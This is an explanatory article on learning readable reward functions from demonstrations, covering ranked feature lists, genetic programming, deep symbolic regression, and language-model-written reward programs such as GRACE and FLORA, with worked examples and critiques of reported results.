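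Baimukashev and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking ignores interactions between features, and they rely on the IRL step to account for those interactions. But that step can only weight features that the ranking selected.

The method adds trajectories from the poorly trained agent to reduce overfitting, but they may be more important than that purpose suggests. In the cart example, adding one slow run with an effort of 2, and giving it the lowest of the other three labels, changes the correlation with speed from −0.17 to 0.34. The slow run shows what the expert avoids, which the good runs don't. The paper reports no test without these trajectories, so it's unclear how much of the method's success depends on them.

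Density estimation adds another source of error. With 17 state variables, a pair of consecutive states has 34 dimensions. Recorded points lie far apart in so many dimensions, so the estimate depends heavily on the width of the bumps.

Despite these problems, the ranking does find useful features. When the researchers picked candidates at random instead, the resulting policies scored −213 on the half-cheetah and 46 on a two-legged walker, compared with 5,514 and 3,108 for the selected features. Across 150 half-cheetah trajectories, returns under the learned reward correlated strongly with the true returns (0.78), but left about 40% of the variation in the true returns unexplained.

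### Results on four simulated robots

The main tests used four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the half-cheetah, the two-legged Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged ant. The ground-truth reward for each favours moving forward and penalises high motor torques. The method used 150 demonstrations per task, except for Hopper, where it used 100. The scores below are ground-truth rewards averaged over ten test runs with three random seeds, and the ± figures show the spread.

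| Reward used for training | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth (the expert) | 6,806 ± 113 | 4,242 ± 31 | 2,901 ± 16 | 1,970 ± 938 |
| Selected features | 5,514 ± 204 | 3,108 ± 296 | 2,110 ± 198 | 2,236 ± 987 |
| Hand-picked features | 4,991 ± 149 | 1,233 ± 209 | 975 ± 382 | 1,095 ± 552 |
| All state variables, no products | 4,923 ± 904 | 1,157 ± 383 | 1,222 ± 606 | 1,681 ± 1,000 |
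| AIRL | 5,264 ± 88 | 1,856 ± 89 | 1,289 ± 165 | −1,189 ± 570 |
| GAIL | 2,186 ± 287 | 872 ± 336 | 628 ± 59 | −389 ± 229 |

The selected features reached 81% of the expert's score on the half-cheetah and 73% on Walker2d and Hopper. On the ant they did slightly better than the expert, but both scores vary so much between runs that the difference means little.

The selected features also beat both neural methods on every task, though they led AIRL by only about 5% on the half-cheetah. The neural baselines may be weaker than they could be, since Fu and colleagues' AIRL scored far above zero with only 50 demonstrations on a version of the ant task. Baimukashev and colleagues attribute the advantage to their method needing less data. That is plausible for such a small model, but they didn't test it by varying the number of demonstrations.

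The learned symbolic rewards are far smaller than the neural reward on every task. They have 12 weights for the half-cheetah, 16 for Walker2d, 10 for Hopper and 20 for the ant. The researchers report 609 parameters for the neural reward on every task. This count matches a network with 17 inputs and one hidden layer of 32 units, so it fits the half-cheetah and Walker2d. The same design would have 417 parameters for Hopper's 11 variables and 929 for the ant's 27.

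Products of variables improved the score much more on Walker2d than on the half-cheetah. A plain list of state variables reached only 37% of the selected features' score on Walker2d, but 89% on the half-cheetah, where it used 17 single-variable terms. Someone who mainly wants to understand the half-cheetah's reward might reasonably accept the 11% lower score.

In the earlier paper, discarding candidate features helped on one of three tasks. On CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, the selected features scored 455 out of 500, while keeping every candidate scored 115. CartPole has only four state variables and therefore 14 candidates of first or second order, so even a short list can contain harmful features. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or accidental correlations caused the difference. On the other two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a two-link arm, keeping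 every candidate worked about as well as selecting.

### Reading the half-cheetah's reward

Baimukashev and colleagues print the reward that they learned for the half-cheetah, using numbered variables. Written out with names from two guides to the simulated robot, the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* and MotrixLab's *Half-Cheetah Robot*, it is:

```
reward =
    1.59 × forward speed
  − 0.03 × height × forward speed
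  + 0.57 × back-thigh velocity × forward speed
  − 0.06 × front-foot velocity × forward speed
  + 0.21 × height² × forward speed
  + 0.21 × height × back-thigh velocity × forward speed
  + 0.31 × tilt × front-shin angle
  − 0.38 × back-thigh angle × front-shin angle
  − 0.83 × height × back-thigh angle × front-shin angle
  − 1.24 × vertical speed²
  + 1.03 × tilt velocity² × front-thigh angle
  + 0.57 × tilt × back-shin angle
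```

Height, tilt and the two speeds refer to the front tip of the body. The reward uses normalised variables, so 0 means average and 1 means one standard deviation above average.

Parts of this are easy to read. The first line rewards running forward, and the penalty on vertical speed² discourages bouncing. It takes a little more work to see how the back thigh's velocity affects the reward for forward speed. If everything else is average, one extra unit of forward speed adds 2.16 when the thigh's velocity is one standard deviation above average, and 1.02 when it is one below.

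The products of joint angles are harder to interpret. The term that multiplies height, back-thigh angle and front-shin angle has the fourth-largest weight in the formula. The learner earns a reward when one or three of these are below average and a penalty when none or two are. The rewarded postures have no obvious purpose in common. The term may help the learner reproduce the expert's gait, but a reader can't tell from it what the expert wants.

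The ground-truth reward is much simpler, with one part for forward movement and one for torque. Torque isn't part of the state, so the learned formula has to use other variables in its place. Baimukashev and colleagues interpret the negative weights on two variables as penalties on joint velocities that correspond to the torque penalty. But one of the two is the back thigh's *angle*, according to the Farama Foundation. It appears only in products, so a larger angle can raise the reward as well as lower it. Baimukashev and colleagues also describe the vertical speed as an angular velocity. Since the method's own designers mislabeled two of the formula's 11 variables, other readers will need clear names even more.

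Interpreting individual weights also requires some caution. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, citing a 2004 result by Abbeel and Ng, that matching the expert's feature totals doesn't determine the weights uniquely. When several features rise and fall together, as they do in a regular gait, a different set of weights might fit almost as well.

The formula did pass a simple editing test, in which the researchers doubled or halved the weight on forward speed and retrained the policy. The average speed was 0.17 with the doubled weight and 0.09 with the halved one, compared with 0.12 for the expert. However, the speeds varied widely around each average (by 0.18 with the doubled weight), and the researchers compared them with the expert's speed, not with that of a policy trained on the unedited formula.

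### Later work on weighted lists

The 2024 tests used only simulated experts and robots, and the method doesn't handle images. Later work still uses weighted sums, often of features chosen in advance. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which infers the reward of another player in a game, describes its reward as interpretable because the features are known. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) also takes the features as given, in a setting with a large population of interacting agents.

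Features can also come from people. Bobu (2022) argues that demonstrations are meant to teach a robot the reward, not the features. After watching one demonstration of carrying a cup, a robot can't tell whether the person wanted to keep the cup upright or just liked curved paths. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people which features of an example they prefer, as well as which of two examples is better. This gives more direct evidence of a feature's relevance than a correlation with trajectory frequency, but it takes people's time.

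*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) also argues for linear rewards, partly because people can interpret them. It fits the weights to people's preferences between trajectories instead of to demonstrations. Each preference rules out some combinations of weights, and the method returns the whole region that remains, so a designer can see how much the preferences leave undecided.

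## Searching the space of formulas

Baimukashev and colleagues used only products of up to three variables as candidates, so their method could not return a ratio such as speed / (1 + effort). A formula search could, but it has to find the formula's structure as well as its constants.

The number of possible structures grows very quickly with length. For the cart, with the four arithmetic operators and three kinds of leaf (speed, effort and an unspecified constant), there are 25,920 expression trees with seven nodes, including the cart's true reward (with effort² written as effort × effort). With 15 nodes there are about 46 billion. Many of these trees represent the same formula, but trying them all is still impractical for a robot with 17 state variables. A search method therefore needs to use the scores of earlier candidates to decide what to try next.

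Bougie, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2024), in *Interpretable Imitation Learning with Symbolic Rewards*, apply such a search to expert demonstrations. They train a neural network to generate candidate rewards, a technique from symbolic regression. They use the network only to find the reward, which is itself a symbolic tree. Genetic programming, the traditional way to search for formulas, needs no network.

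### Breeding formulas

Genetic programming starts with a population of random trees, scores each one, and creates the next generation from the better ones. *Mutation* replaces a random branch of a tree with a new random branch. *Crossover* moves a branch from one tree to another. For example, crossover between speed − effort and speed × (0.1 × effort²) can replace the leaf "effort" in the first tree with the branch 0.1 × effort² from the second, which gives the cart's true reward, speed − 0.1 × effort². *Selection* decides which trees become parents, often through small tournaments. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017), which searches for readable policies instead of rewards, uses tournaments of three. It produces 45% of each new generation by crossover and fills another 30% with new random trees to keep the population varied.

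*Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Sheikh, Khadka et al., 2020) uses genetic programming to evolve reward formulas. This isn't IRL, because the method uses no demonstrations. It scores a formula by training a policy on it and adding up the task reward that policy earns over an episode, so it requires an existing measure of success. The evolved formula helps with training by giving the policy feedback at every step, while the task gives only a total at the end.

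Of the 50 policies in the population, half each have a symbolic tree and learn from its output by ordinary reinforcement learning. The other half have no tree and evolve through random changes to their network weights. All 50 add their experience to a shared store, and the policies that have trees learn from it. At the end of each generation, the algorithm ranks the policies that have trees by their real episode totals, keeps the best trees, and breeds replacements for the rest.

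This mixture clearly outperformed evolution without symbolic rewards on the half-cheetah, ant and hopper, but evolution alone learned slightly faster on a simulated swimmer. Policies trained only on symbolic rewards did poorly on these robots, so the formulas helped the population but weren't good enough to train a policy on their own. On two simple games, PixelCopter and Catcher, the formulas alone were enough to reach the maximum score.

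Sheikh and colleagues print one of the rewards that evolved for PixelCopter, a game about steering a helicopter past blocks. It has 22 operations, including cosines, a tangent, nested maximums and an if-then-else. They say it appears to rely on trigonometric transformations of positions, but they don't claim that it is interpretable. They contrast it with a neural alternative that has 5,634 parameters.

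With some patience, a reader can simplify this reward much further. The last line returns the smaller of two numbers. One is the action divided by 10. The other is 1 if two intermediate quantities are equal and 0 otherwise. The first of those quantities is minus an absolute value, so it is never positive. The second is either at least 0.1 or the square of the action, so it is never negative. They can be equal only if both are 0, which requires the action to be 0, and then the action divided by 10 is 0 as well. So the code always returns

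r = min(action / 10, 0)

The positions of the helicopter and the blocks have no effect. If the game codes its actions as 0 and 1, this reward is 0 whatever the agent does, and the policy can't have learned anything from it. Any success would then have to come from somewhere else, such as the ranking of policies by their real scores. Sheikh and colleagues don't mention this. The example supports symbolic rewards in that a few lines of reasoning are enough to work out what the formula does, which would be much harder with 5,634 weights. But it also shows that even the people who publish a formula with 22 explicit operations can easily misunderstand it.

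### Writing a formula one token at a time

Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep symbolic regression*, replaced breeding with a generator. This is a *recurrent* neural network, which produces a sequence one item at a time and remembers what it has produced so far. Each item is a *token*: an operator, a variable or a placeholder for a constant. The sequence starts at the top of the expression tree and finishes each left branch before starting the right one. With a "square" operator, the cart's reward becomes

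−, speed, ×, constant, square, effort

At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token in its library, and the algorithm samples one token according to those probabilities. The network takes the new token's parent and sibling in the tree as inputs, because neighbours in the sequence can be far apart in the tree. For the third token here, the parent is the minus sign and the sibling is "speed".

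The sequence needs no brackets or end marker because every operator takes a known number of arguments. The minus sign opens two empty places. "Speed" fills one, and the multiplication sign fills the other but opens two more. The formula is complete when "effort" fills the last empty place.

The probability of a formula is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the six tokens above have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the network generates this formula about once in 4,200 attempts. Training raises the probability of good formulas.

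Before each formula is scored, a standard numerical optimiser fits its constants to the data. The score is 1 / (1 + error), where the error is the typical gap between the formula's output and the target value, divided by the spread of the target values. A perfect formula scores 1, and a formula that always outputs the average target value scores 0.5. Fitting the constants first prevents the search from discarding a good structure because of a bad initial constant, but it requires solving a small optimisation problem for every candidate.

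The generator can also avoid pointless formulas as it builds them. Petersen and colleagues set a token's probability to zero if it would create an operator with only constants below it, a logarithm directly above an exponential, or one trigonometric function inside another. Genetic programming usually breeds a tree first and rejects it afterwards if it breaks one of these rules. In Petersen and colleagues' tests, this made genetic programming perform worse.

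### Learning only from the best formulas

Changing a token in a formula can change its score abruptly, so ordinary backpropagation can't pass the score back to the network's weights. Petersen and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. Each token counts as an action, and the score is the reward at the end of the episode. Standard reinforcement learning would maximise the average score, but someone searching for a formula keeps only the best one, however bad the others are.

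Their *risk-seeking policy gradient* therefore uses only the top fraction of each batch:

gradient ≈ 1 / (top fraction × batch size) × sum over top formulas of (score − threshold) × ∇ log p(formula)

The threshold is the score that separates the top fraction from the rest. The last factor, ∇ log p(formula), is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make that formula more probable.

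Suppose that the network writes ten formulas. It currently starts a formula with a minus sign with probability 0.3, a plus sign with probability 0.3 and a multiplication sign with probability 0.4. The scores are:

| First token | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| − | 0.80, 0.12, 0.10 | 0.34 |
| + | 0.60, 0.36, 0.30 | 0.42 |
| × | 0.50, 0.48, 0.48, 0.46 | 0.48 |

With a top fraction of 20%, only the best two of the ten formulas, which scored 0.80 and 0.60, have any influence. The threshold is the 80th percentile of the scores, which is 0.52 if we interpolate between 0.50 and 0.60. The best formula's gradient gets a weight of (0.80 − 0.52) / 2 = 0.14, and the second-best formula's gets (0.60 − 0.52) / 2 = 0.04.

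To see the effect on the first token, suppose that its probabilities come from three adjustable numbers, one for each token, through the usual softmax function. Making one token more probable then raises its own number by 1 minus its probability, and lowers each of the other numbers by that number's own probability. The changes are:

- minus sign: 0.14 × 0.7 − 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.086
- plus sign: −0.14 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.7 = −0.014
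- multiplication sign: −0.14 × 0.4 − 0.04 × 0.4 = −0.072

With a step size of 1, the probability of starting with a minus sign rises from 0.30 to 0.33, and that of starting with a multiplication sign falls from 0.40 to 0.37. A standard update would compare all ten scores with their average of 0.42. It would lower the minus sign's probability to 0.29 and raise the multiplication sign's to 0.41, because most of the formulas that start with a minus sign are bad. This would shift probability towards safe, mediocre formulas and away from the structure that produced the best one.

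The generator can converge too early on formulas that scored well in the first few batches. Petersen and colleagues add a bonus for unpredictability to the objective, which keeps some probability on other formulas.

They tested the method on 12 standard problems, each with a known formula. For each problem they ran 100 searches of 2 million formulas each, and they counted only exact recovery as a success. The risk-seeking generator succeeded in 83.6% of searches on average, compared with 60.1% for genetic programming and 73.9% for Eureqa, a commercial program. The same generator with a standard gradient succeeded in 46.7%. For the sum of the first six powers of x, the risk-seeking version found the formula in every search, while the standard version found it in 1% of searches.

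These problems are much easier than inferring a robot's reward, because they have one or two variables and every data point includes the correct output. Even so, none of the methods that attempted x⁴ − x³ + ½y² − y ever recovered it. That is worrying because the formula is only a weighted sum of four powers, while the half-cheetah's learned reward in the previous section was a longer sum over 11 variables.

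### Using the search on expert data

Bougie and colleagues use the same kind of generator to produce rewards from expert data. They train a recurrent network with the risk-seeking gradient to generate hierarchical rewards made of simple symbolic trees. They tested the method on MuJoCo robots and on a simulator of a chemical plant. The plant is a good test case for readable rewards because its operators would have reason to inspect a controller's objective before trusting it.

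In their abstract, Bougie and colleagues argue that experts can edit the discovered formulas. They also report that the discovered rewards speed up training significantly and perform as well as neural-network methods or better, but the abstract gives no figures for this claim, which is only about performance. A policy can perform well under a reward that misstates the expert's aim, as the cart does under −|effort − 7|. Testing whether the search has found the expert's aim would require comparing the formula with the ground-truth reward or retraining the policy under changed conditions.

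### Why scoring a reward is expensive

Demonstrations contain no reward values, so the direct way to judge a candidate reward is to train a policy on it and compare that policy with the expert. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021) points out that older IRL methods also retrain a policy after every adjustment. With a weighted list, though, each trained policy shows which way to move the weights. A formula search also has to try structures that turn out to be useless, and each might need its own policy.

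One of Petersen and colleagues' searches covered 2 million formulas. Training a policy for one minute on each would take almost four years on a single machine, and robot policies usually take much longer to train. Sheikh and colleagues used 150 million simulation frames for each robot run, and they call the search for a reward their main bottleneck.

Skipping the training and scoring every formula on existing runs can rank a wrong formula above the true reward. Suppose we have recordings of the cart's expert, who pushes with effort 7, and of a poor learner, who pushes with effort 2. We can compute the return of both runs under any candidate formula and apply the maximum-entropy score to just these two. The true reward gives the expert's run a probability of 0.9987. The formula r = speed gives it more than 0.9999999, because the expert's return exceeds the learner's by much more when the formula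 doesn't penalize effort.

A policy trained on r = speed pushes as hard as the motor allows, say with effort 12. Adding this run to the other two lowers the probability of the expert's run under r = speed to about 1 in 150 million, while under the true reward it is still 0.998. The two original recordings couldn't expose the mistake because nobody in them pushed too hard.

The search can therefore train fewer policies. It scores all the candidates on the available runs, trains a policy only on the highest-scoring one, adds that policy's runs to the collection, and repeats. In the cart example, one training run is enough to reject r = speed, and the same run also counts against every other formula that rewards excessive effort. Adversarial IRL saves training in a similar way. With the current policy fixed, each formula can replace r in AIRL's discriminator and be scored in one pass over the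 data.

The drawback of this saving is that a formula can be selected for exploiting the current learner's particular weakness. If the learner pushes too gently, any formula that rewards effort looks good. When the next policy pushes too hard, a neural reward can adjust its weights gradually, but a formula may need a different structure, and the policy would then have to adapt to a sudden change in its reward.

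Two other ways to make the search more efficient don't depend on the score. One is Sheikh and colleagues' shared store of experience. Each tree can compute its own reward for a recorded step, so the same step can help train many policies. The other is to propose better formulas, so that fewer trials are wasted. *GRACE*, for instance, uses a language model within an evolutionary search.

### Keeping formulas short

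Formula searches tend to produce long formulas because an extra branch can fit a little more of the noise in the data. In genetic programming, branches that do nothing can also survive, since they don't lower the score. Programmers call this growth *bloat*, and the PixelCopter reward is an extreme example. A small penalty on length would have favoured min(action / 10, 0), which gives exactly the same rewards.

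The simplest way to control a formula's length is a hard limit. Petersen and colleagues allow between 4 and 30 tokens, which just excludes a sum of eight weighted features, because that takes 31. The half-cheetah reward of Baimukashev and colleagues takes 77 when written with only addition and multiplication. A search with a 30-token limit can return structures that a weighted list can't express, but it excludes many of the rewards that a weighted list can express.

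A limit on depth still allows large formulas, since a tree with five levels of two-argument operators can have 63 nodes. Perhaps for this reason, the 2017 work on readable policies limits complexity to 100 as well as depth to 5. Sheikh and colleagues restrict their trees to three "operational layers", but the PixelCopter code nests functions ten deep, so a layer must be able to hold several operations.

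A penalty is more flexible than a limit because it allows a longer formula if the improvement is large enough. *Deep Symbolic Optimization* (2025), which describes a general framework for searching with a generator network, notes that the score can depend on any property of the formula, not only its fit. A designer could therefore lower the score for every token, or lower it more for operators that are hard to read, such as a tangent. The framework also lets designers build knowledge of the subject into the generator as constraints or as *priors*, which make some tokens more or less likely from the start.

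The length of the learned formula depends on both the size of the penalty and the amount of data. Suppose the score is the total log-probability of the demonstrations minus 1 for each node in the formula, and a new term with four nodes raises the log-probability of each demonstration by 0.05. With 10 demonstrations, the term adds 0.5 to the log-probability but 4 to the penalty, so the search rejects it. With 100 demonstrations, it adds 5 to the log-probability, so the search accepts it. More data therefore leads to longer formulas under the same penalty. This is sensible if the extra term reflects a real preference, but if it reflects a habit or a systematic mistake by the expert, more data only makes the search more likely to include it.

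A method can also save the most accurate formula at each length and let a person choose, instead of fixing the penalty in advance. This set is the *Pareto front*, in which no formula is both shorter and more accurate than another. When Petersen and colleagues added noise to their data, the most accurate formula might have been fitting the noise, so they counted a search as successful if the right formula was anywhere on the front. They could check this because they knew the right formula, but someone inferring an unknown reward would still have to decide which one on the front to believe.

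### Fitting a formula to known reward values

The search takes much less computation if people can supply the reward values directly, because no policy needs training until the formula is ready. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, an undated manuscript, takes this approach, using human ratings instead of demonstrations. Four people watched recordings of a simulated robot arm and rated how well it was doing. On average, they rated fewer than 10% of the moments in a recording, and the method interpolated the rest. AI Feynman, a program that uses neural networks to find ways of simplifying a regression problem, then fitted formulas to the ratings.

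For one of three tasks, knocking a puck across a slippery surface, the method recovered the distance between object and goal from only 1,000 recorded steps. The ratings for these steps came from the last, most competent tenth of the recordings. According to the manuscript, policies trained on the formulas did considerably better than those trained on a neural network fitted to the same ratings. Both approaches failed when the researchers used all the recordings, including early ones in which the arm hardly moved. People had given many of these steps the same rating, so there were no differences for a formula to explain.

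A larger sample of 3,000 steps, which included somewhat less competent behaviour, produced a different formula for the puck:

r = −23 × (first gap × second gap)²

The second gap is the distance between puck and goal along one side of the table, and the first combines the other two directions. According to the manuscript, this suggests that the raters cared most about the second gap. But the reward reaches its maximum of 0 whenever *either* gap is 0, so a puck that lines up with the goal in one direction gets the maximum reward even if it stops far short in another. Anyone who reads the formula can see this before training a policy on it.

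Another experiment used the ground-truth rewards from a maze task, where the reward falls off exponentially with distance from the goal. Instead of recovering this formula, the method returned one that uses cosines of the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. Agents reportedly learned to navigate faster with this substitute, probably because it slopes more gently far from the goal. However, cosines repeat, so the reward about 6.28 units from the goal along either axis is as high as at the goal itself. This makes no difference in a small maze, but in a larger one the agent could settle at one of these points instead of the goal.

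The values could also come from a neural reward that an IRL method has already learned. The formula would then reproduce the network's errors, and it would also have to fit any shaping in the network's reward. Even if the expert's aim has a short formula, the aim plus an arbitrary potential may not have one. A close average fit isn't enough, because training pushes the policy toward the states where the formula's reward is highest, and an error there matters more than many small errors elsewhere.

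## Rewards written as programs by language models

Genetic programming changes formulas at random, whereas a language model can make better-informed changes. Its prompt can include the current reward program, the expert's demonstrations and the states that the reward gets wrong. The model then rewrites the program to fix those mistakes.

*GRACE*, short for Generating Rewards as Code, applies this idea to IRL. Sapora and colleagues at Apple published it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Their search still keeps a population of candidates and selects the fittest, but a language model mutates them.

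### From demonstrations to a program

GRACE starts with expert trajectories and *negatives*, which are trajectories from an agent that acts at random. The language model, usually GPT-4o, receives a sample of the expert trajectories and writes initial reward programs, each of which takes a state and returns a number. The model can also identify the expert states that complete the task, and GRACE then adds all the other expert states to the negatives.

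The fitness of a program measures how well it separates the two groups. It uses AIRL's discriminator, D = exp(r) / (exp(r) + policy probability), with the program's output as r:

fitness = average log D over expert states + average log(1 − D) over negatives

Suppose the policy probability is 0.25 everywhere. A program that returns 2 for every expert state and −2 for every negative has a fitness of −0.47. One that returns 2 for everything has a fitness of −3.45, because D is then close to 1 for the negatives too. Scoring a program requires no policy training, so GRACE can try many programs.

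In each generation, GRACE picks programs to rewrite with probability proportional to exp(fitness). In the example, it would pick the first program about 20 times as often as the second. The prompt for each rewrite contains the program's code, a random sample of states it scores badly, and the reward it gives each one. The prompt can also contain the output of a debugging function that the language model wrote earlier, such as the average of each variable for the expert and for the negatives. GRACE then keeps the best 20 programs, old or new. With 20 rewrites in each of 100 generations, a full search takes 2,000 calls to the language model.

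Next, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a policy using the best program as the reward. The search then resumes with the policy's trajectories added to the negatives. This step catches rewards that work only on the original recordings, as r = speed did for the cart. Sapora and colleagues repeated this process for ten rounds on simulated robots. On their other two benchmarks, they judged the original negatives sufficient and added no policy trajectories.

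A program sometimes separates the states well but is hard to learn from, for example because it gives almost no reward until the agent reaches the goal. In that case, GRACE gives the language model complete expert trajectories, with the current reward at every step, and asks for a reward that rises steadily along them. On a task that involves opening two doors, the agent got stuck under the original program but learned to solve it after this reshaping.

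### Reading one of the programs

The two-door task belongs to BabyAI, a family of grid games in which an agent follows written instructions. This is the core of a program that GRACE evolved for reaching an object:

```python
if self._is_target_in_front(agent_pos, state):
    return 100.0

dists = np.abs(target_positions - agent_pos).sum(axis=1)
min_dist = int(dists.min())
return 1.0 / (1.0 + min_dist)
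```

The agent gets a reward of 100 when the target is directly in front of it. Otherwise it gets 1 / (1 + distance), where distance is the number of squares to the nearest target along rows and columns, so it gets 0.5 on a neighbouring square and 0.25 three squares away. An earlier version also gave 100 when the agent stood next to the target in any direction, or when the target had disappeared from the grid. Later rewrites removed both rules.

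A reader who knows the training settings can find a flaw in this program. Sapora and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.999 and episodes of 100 steps for BabyAI. An agent that stands next to the target but faces away earns 0.5 per step. Waiting one more step delays the reward of 100 for facing the target, which lowers its discounted value by only 0.1. The best policy under this program is to wait beside the target until the episode is nearly over before turning to face it. The success rate wouldn't reveal the delay, because the agent still reaches the target in time.

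### What an accuracy of 1.0 means

For each of 20 BabyAI tasks, Sapora and colleagues gave GRACE eight expert trajectories from a scripted bot and eight negative ones from an untrained agent. Because a BabyAI episode ends on success, they counted only the last state of each expert trajectory as an expert state. They then tested the finished programs on the remaining trajectories, nearly 1,000 per task, and accuracy reached 1.0 on every task.

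This means that the program gave every expert state a higher reward than every negative. (It can't be the fitness defined above, because a sum of log probabilities never exceeds 0, although the paper uses the two words interchangeably.) Ranking the expert above the negatives in the data is a much weaker result than recovering the expert's aim.

The difference shows in SortColors, a task where the agent has to put a red ball in the right-hand room and a blue ball in the left-hand room. GRACE sometimes returned a program that rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. An untrained agent rarely does even that, so this program could separate expert trajectories from the untrained agent's almost perfectly. Sapora and colleagues note that adding one suitable negative trajectory, or the learner's own trajectories, would fix the mistake.

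The Android test is even easier to pass. It uses recordings of people operating phone apps, and the 28 expert trajectories all come from the Clock app: 12 of setting a timer, 8 of pausing a stopwatch and 8 of running one. The roughly 800 negatives come from other apps, such as Calculator, Calendar and Settings. A program that only checks whether the Clock app is open would rank every Clock screen above all of these. The only negatives from inside the Clock app would be expert states that the language model had set aside as irrelevant. The test set also had only five or six expert trajectories, so an accuracy of 1.0 is weak evidence that the reward function is good.

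The timer program in the paper's appendix checks more than the app. It gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab and up to 0.7 for correct digits. When the task is to set a five-minute timer, the agent earns 0.43 after typing 5, 0.67 after typing 50 and 100 after typing 500, which is 5 minutes and 0 seconds on the phone's timer. The program can only parse times written in digits, so if the instruction contains "half an hour", it defaults to one minute and gives the agent 100 for setting that.

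### Training agents on the programs

A more demanding test is to train a new policy on each program and count how often the policy succeeds. The table shows some of the BabyAI success rates after 10 million training steps.

| Task | Ground-truth reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
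| GoToDoor | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| PickupLoc | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Open | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| PlaceBetween | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SortColors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE matched or beat GAIL on all 20 tasks with 1/250 as many demonstrations. Given only eight demonstrations, GAIL had a success rate near zero on most tasks. GRACE also beat the ground-truth reward on several tasks, probably because the ground-truth reward is given only for success, while GRACE's programs also reward progress.

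The comparison with GAIL isn't entirely fair, though. GAIL's reward model, a neural network with half a billion parameters, took images as input, while GRACE's programs read a grid that lists the type and colour of every object. Some of the difference may therefore come from the easier input, and a GAIL discriminator that read the same grid would have been a better baseline.

In the last row of the table, a single program covers many tasks, and what it rewards depends on the instruction. During the search for this program, the language model wrote many new helper functions in the first ten generations and then mostly reused them. Reuse also makes the program easier to read, because readers only need to understand a function such as "find the agent's position" once.

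The Android results are harder to interpret. Sapora and colleagues trained an agent on three clock tasks in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone, once with the ground-truth reward and once with GRACE's reward programs. Average success stayed between roughly 0.68 and 0.72 in both cases. The programs worked about as well as the true reward, but the agent improved little with either.

### Guidance that can't change the goal

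The agent that waits beside its target shows the danger of adding guidance directly to a reward. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead add guidance through potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged. They designed their method, FLORA, for real robots that see through a camera and receive a reward only when they succeed. FLORA uses five demonstrations to learn a program that measures progress on a task. The program's output serves as the potential.

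A program can't do much with raw pixels, so FLORA first turns the video into motion tracks. A person or an object detector marks the relevant objects, such as the gripper and the box, once for each type of task. An image-matching model finds the same objects at the start of every new episode, and a tracker follows points on them in three dimensions. FLORA then expresses the points' positions relative to the objects. Moving the camera or repainting the box therefore changes the program's input very little.

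GPT-4.1 splits the task into stages and labels each moment of the demonstrations with its stage. It then writes candidate programs, each of which takes the current tracks and those from the start of the episode and returns a progress value and a stage. For opening a box, a program might measure how close the gripper is to the lid and then how far the lid has turned.

The language model chooses this structure and suggests initial constants, such as how close counts as "touching". *Bayesian optimisation* then tunes the constants. This technique builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the constants, and uses the model to decide which values to try next. The score has three parts:

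- the share of moments at which the program's stage matches GPT-4.1's label
- the rank correlation between progress and time, which is 1 if progress always rises
- the share of steps at which the shaping term is zero or positive

A demonstration might have five recorded moments with progress values of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. If the program's stage matches the label at four of the five moments, the first part is 0.8. The values 0.5 and 0.4 are out of order, which lowers the rank correlation to 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, three of the four shaping terms are positive, so the third part is 0.75. FLORA computes a weighted sum of the three parts, using fixed weights, and adds up the results over all the demonstrations.

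FLORA tunes the constants on three of the five demonstrations and uses the other two to help choose between structures. GPT-4.1 receives the best programs with their scores and plots of their progress values, and writes the next batch. The robot doesn't have to move during this search, which takes one to eight hours per task.

### The milestone bonus

Ordinary shaping rewards cancel out when a robot loses its progress. Suppose that picking up a bulb raises the potential from 0 to 0.5, that dropping it lowers the potential back to 0, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Picking up the bulb gives a reward of 0.45. Dropping it one step later gives a reward of −0.5, which is −0.45 after discounting. The total is zero, the same as for doing nothing, so the robot gets little indication that picking up the bulb was a good start. Xu and colleagues call this *potential collapse*.

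Their remedy is a second potential that never falls. FLORA divides progress into equal levels, remembers the highest level that the robot has reached in the episode, and adds up a bonus for every level so far. The complete reward is:

new r = success signal + shaping from progress + shaping from milestones

With a milestone bonus of 1 for picking up the bulb, the robot earns an extra 0.9 at that step. The milestone still counts after the robot drops the bulb, so the shaping term is 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 at every later step. The failed attempt is 0.81 ahead of doing nothing after two steps and 0.12 ahead after 20.

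Xu and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under the complete reward is also optimal under the success signal alone, for any discount factor below 1. They first treat the highest milestone reached so far as part of the state. Both kinds of guidance are then ordinary potentials over this larger state, so the shaping theorem applies. Adding the milestone to the state doesn't change the task, because the milestone affects neither how the objects move nor when the robot succeeds. A policy that uses the milestone therefore can't do better than the best policy that ignores it.

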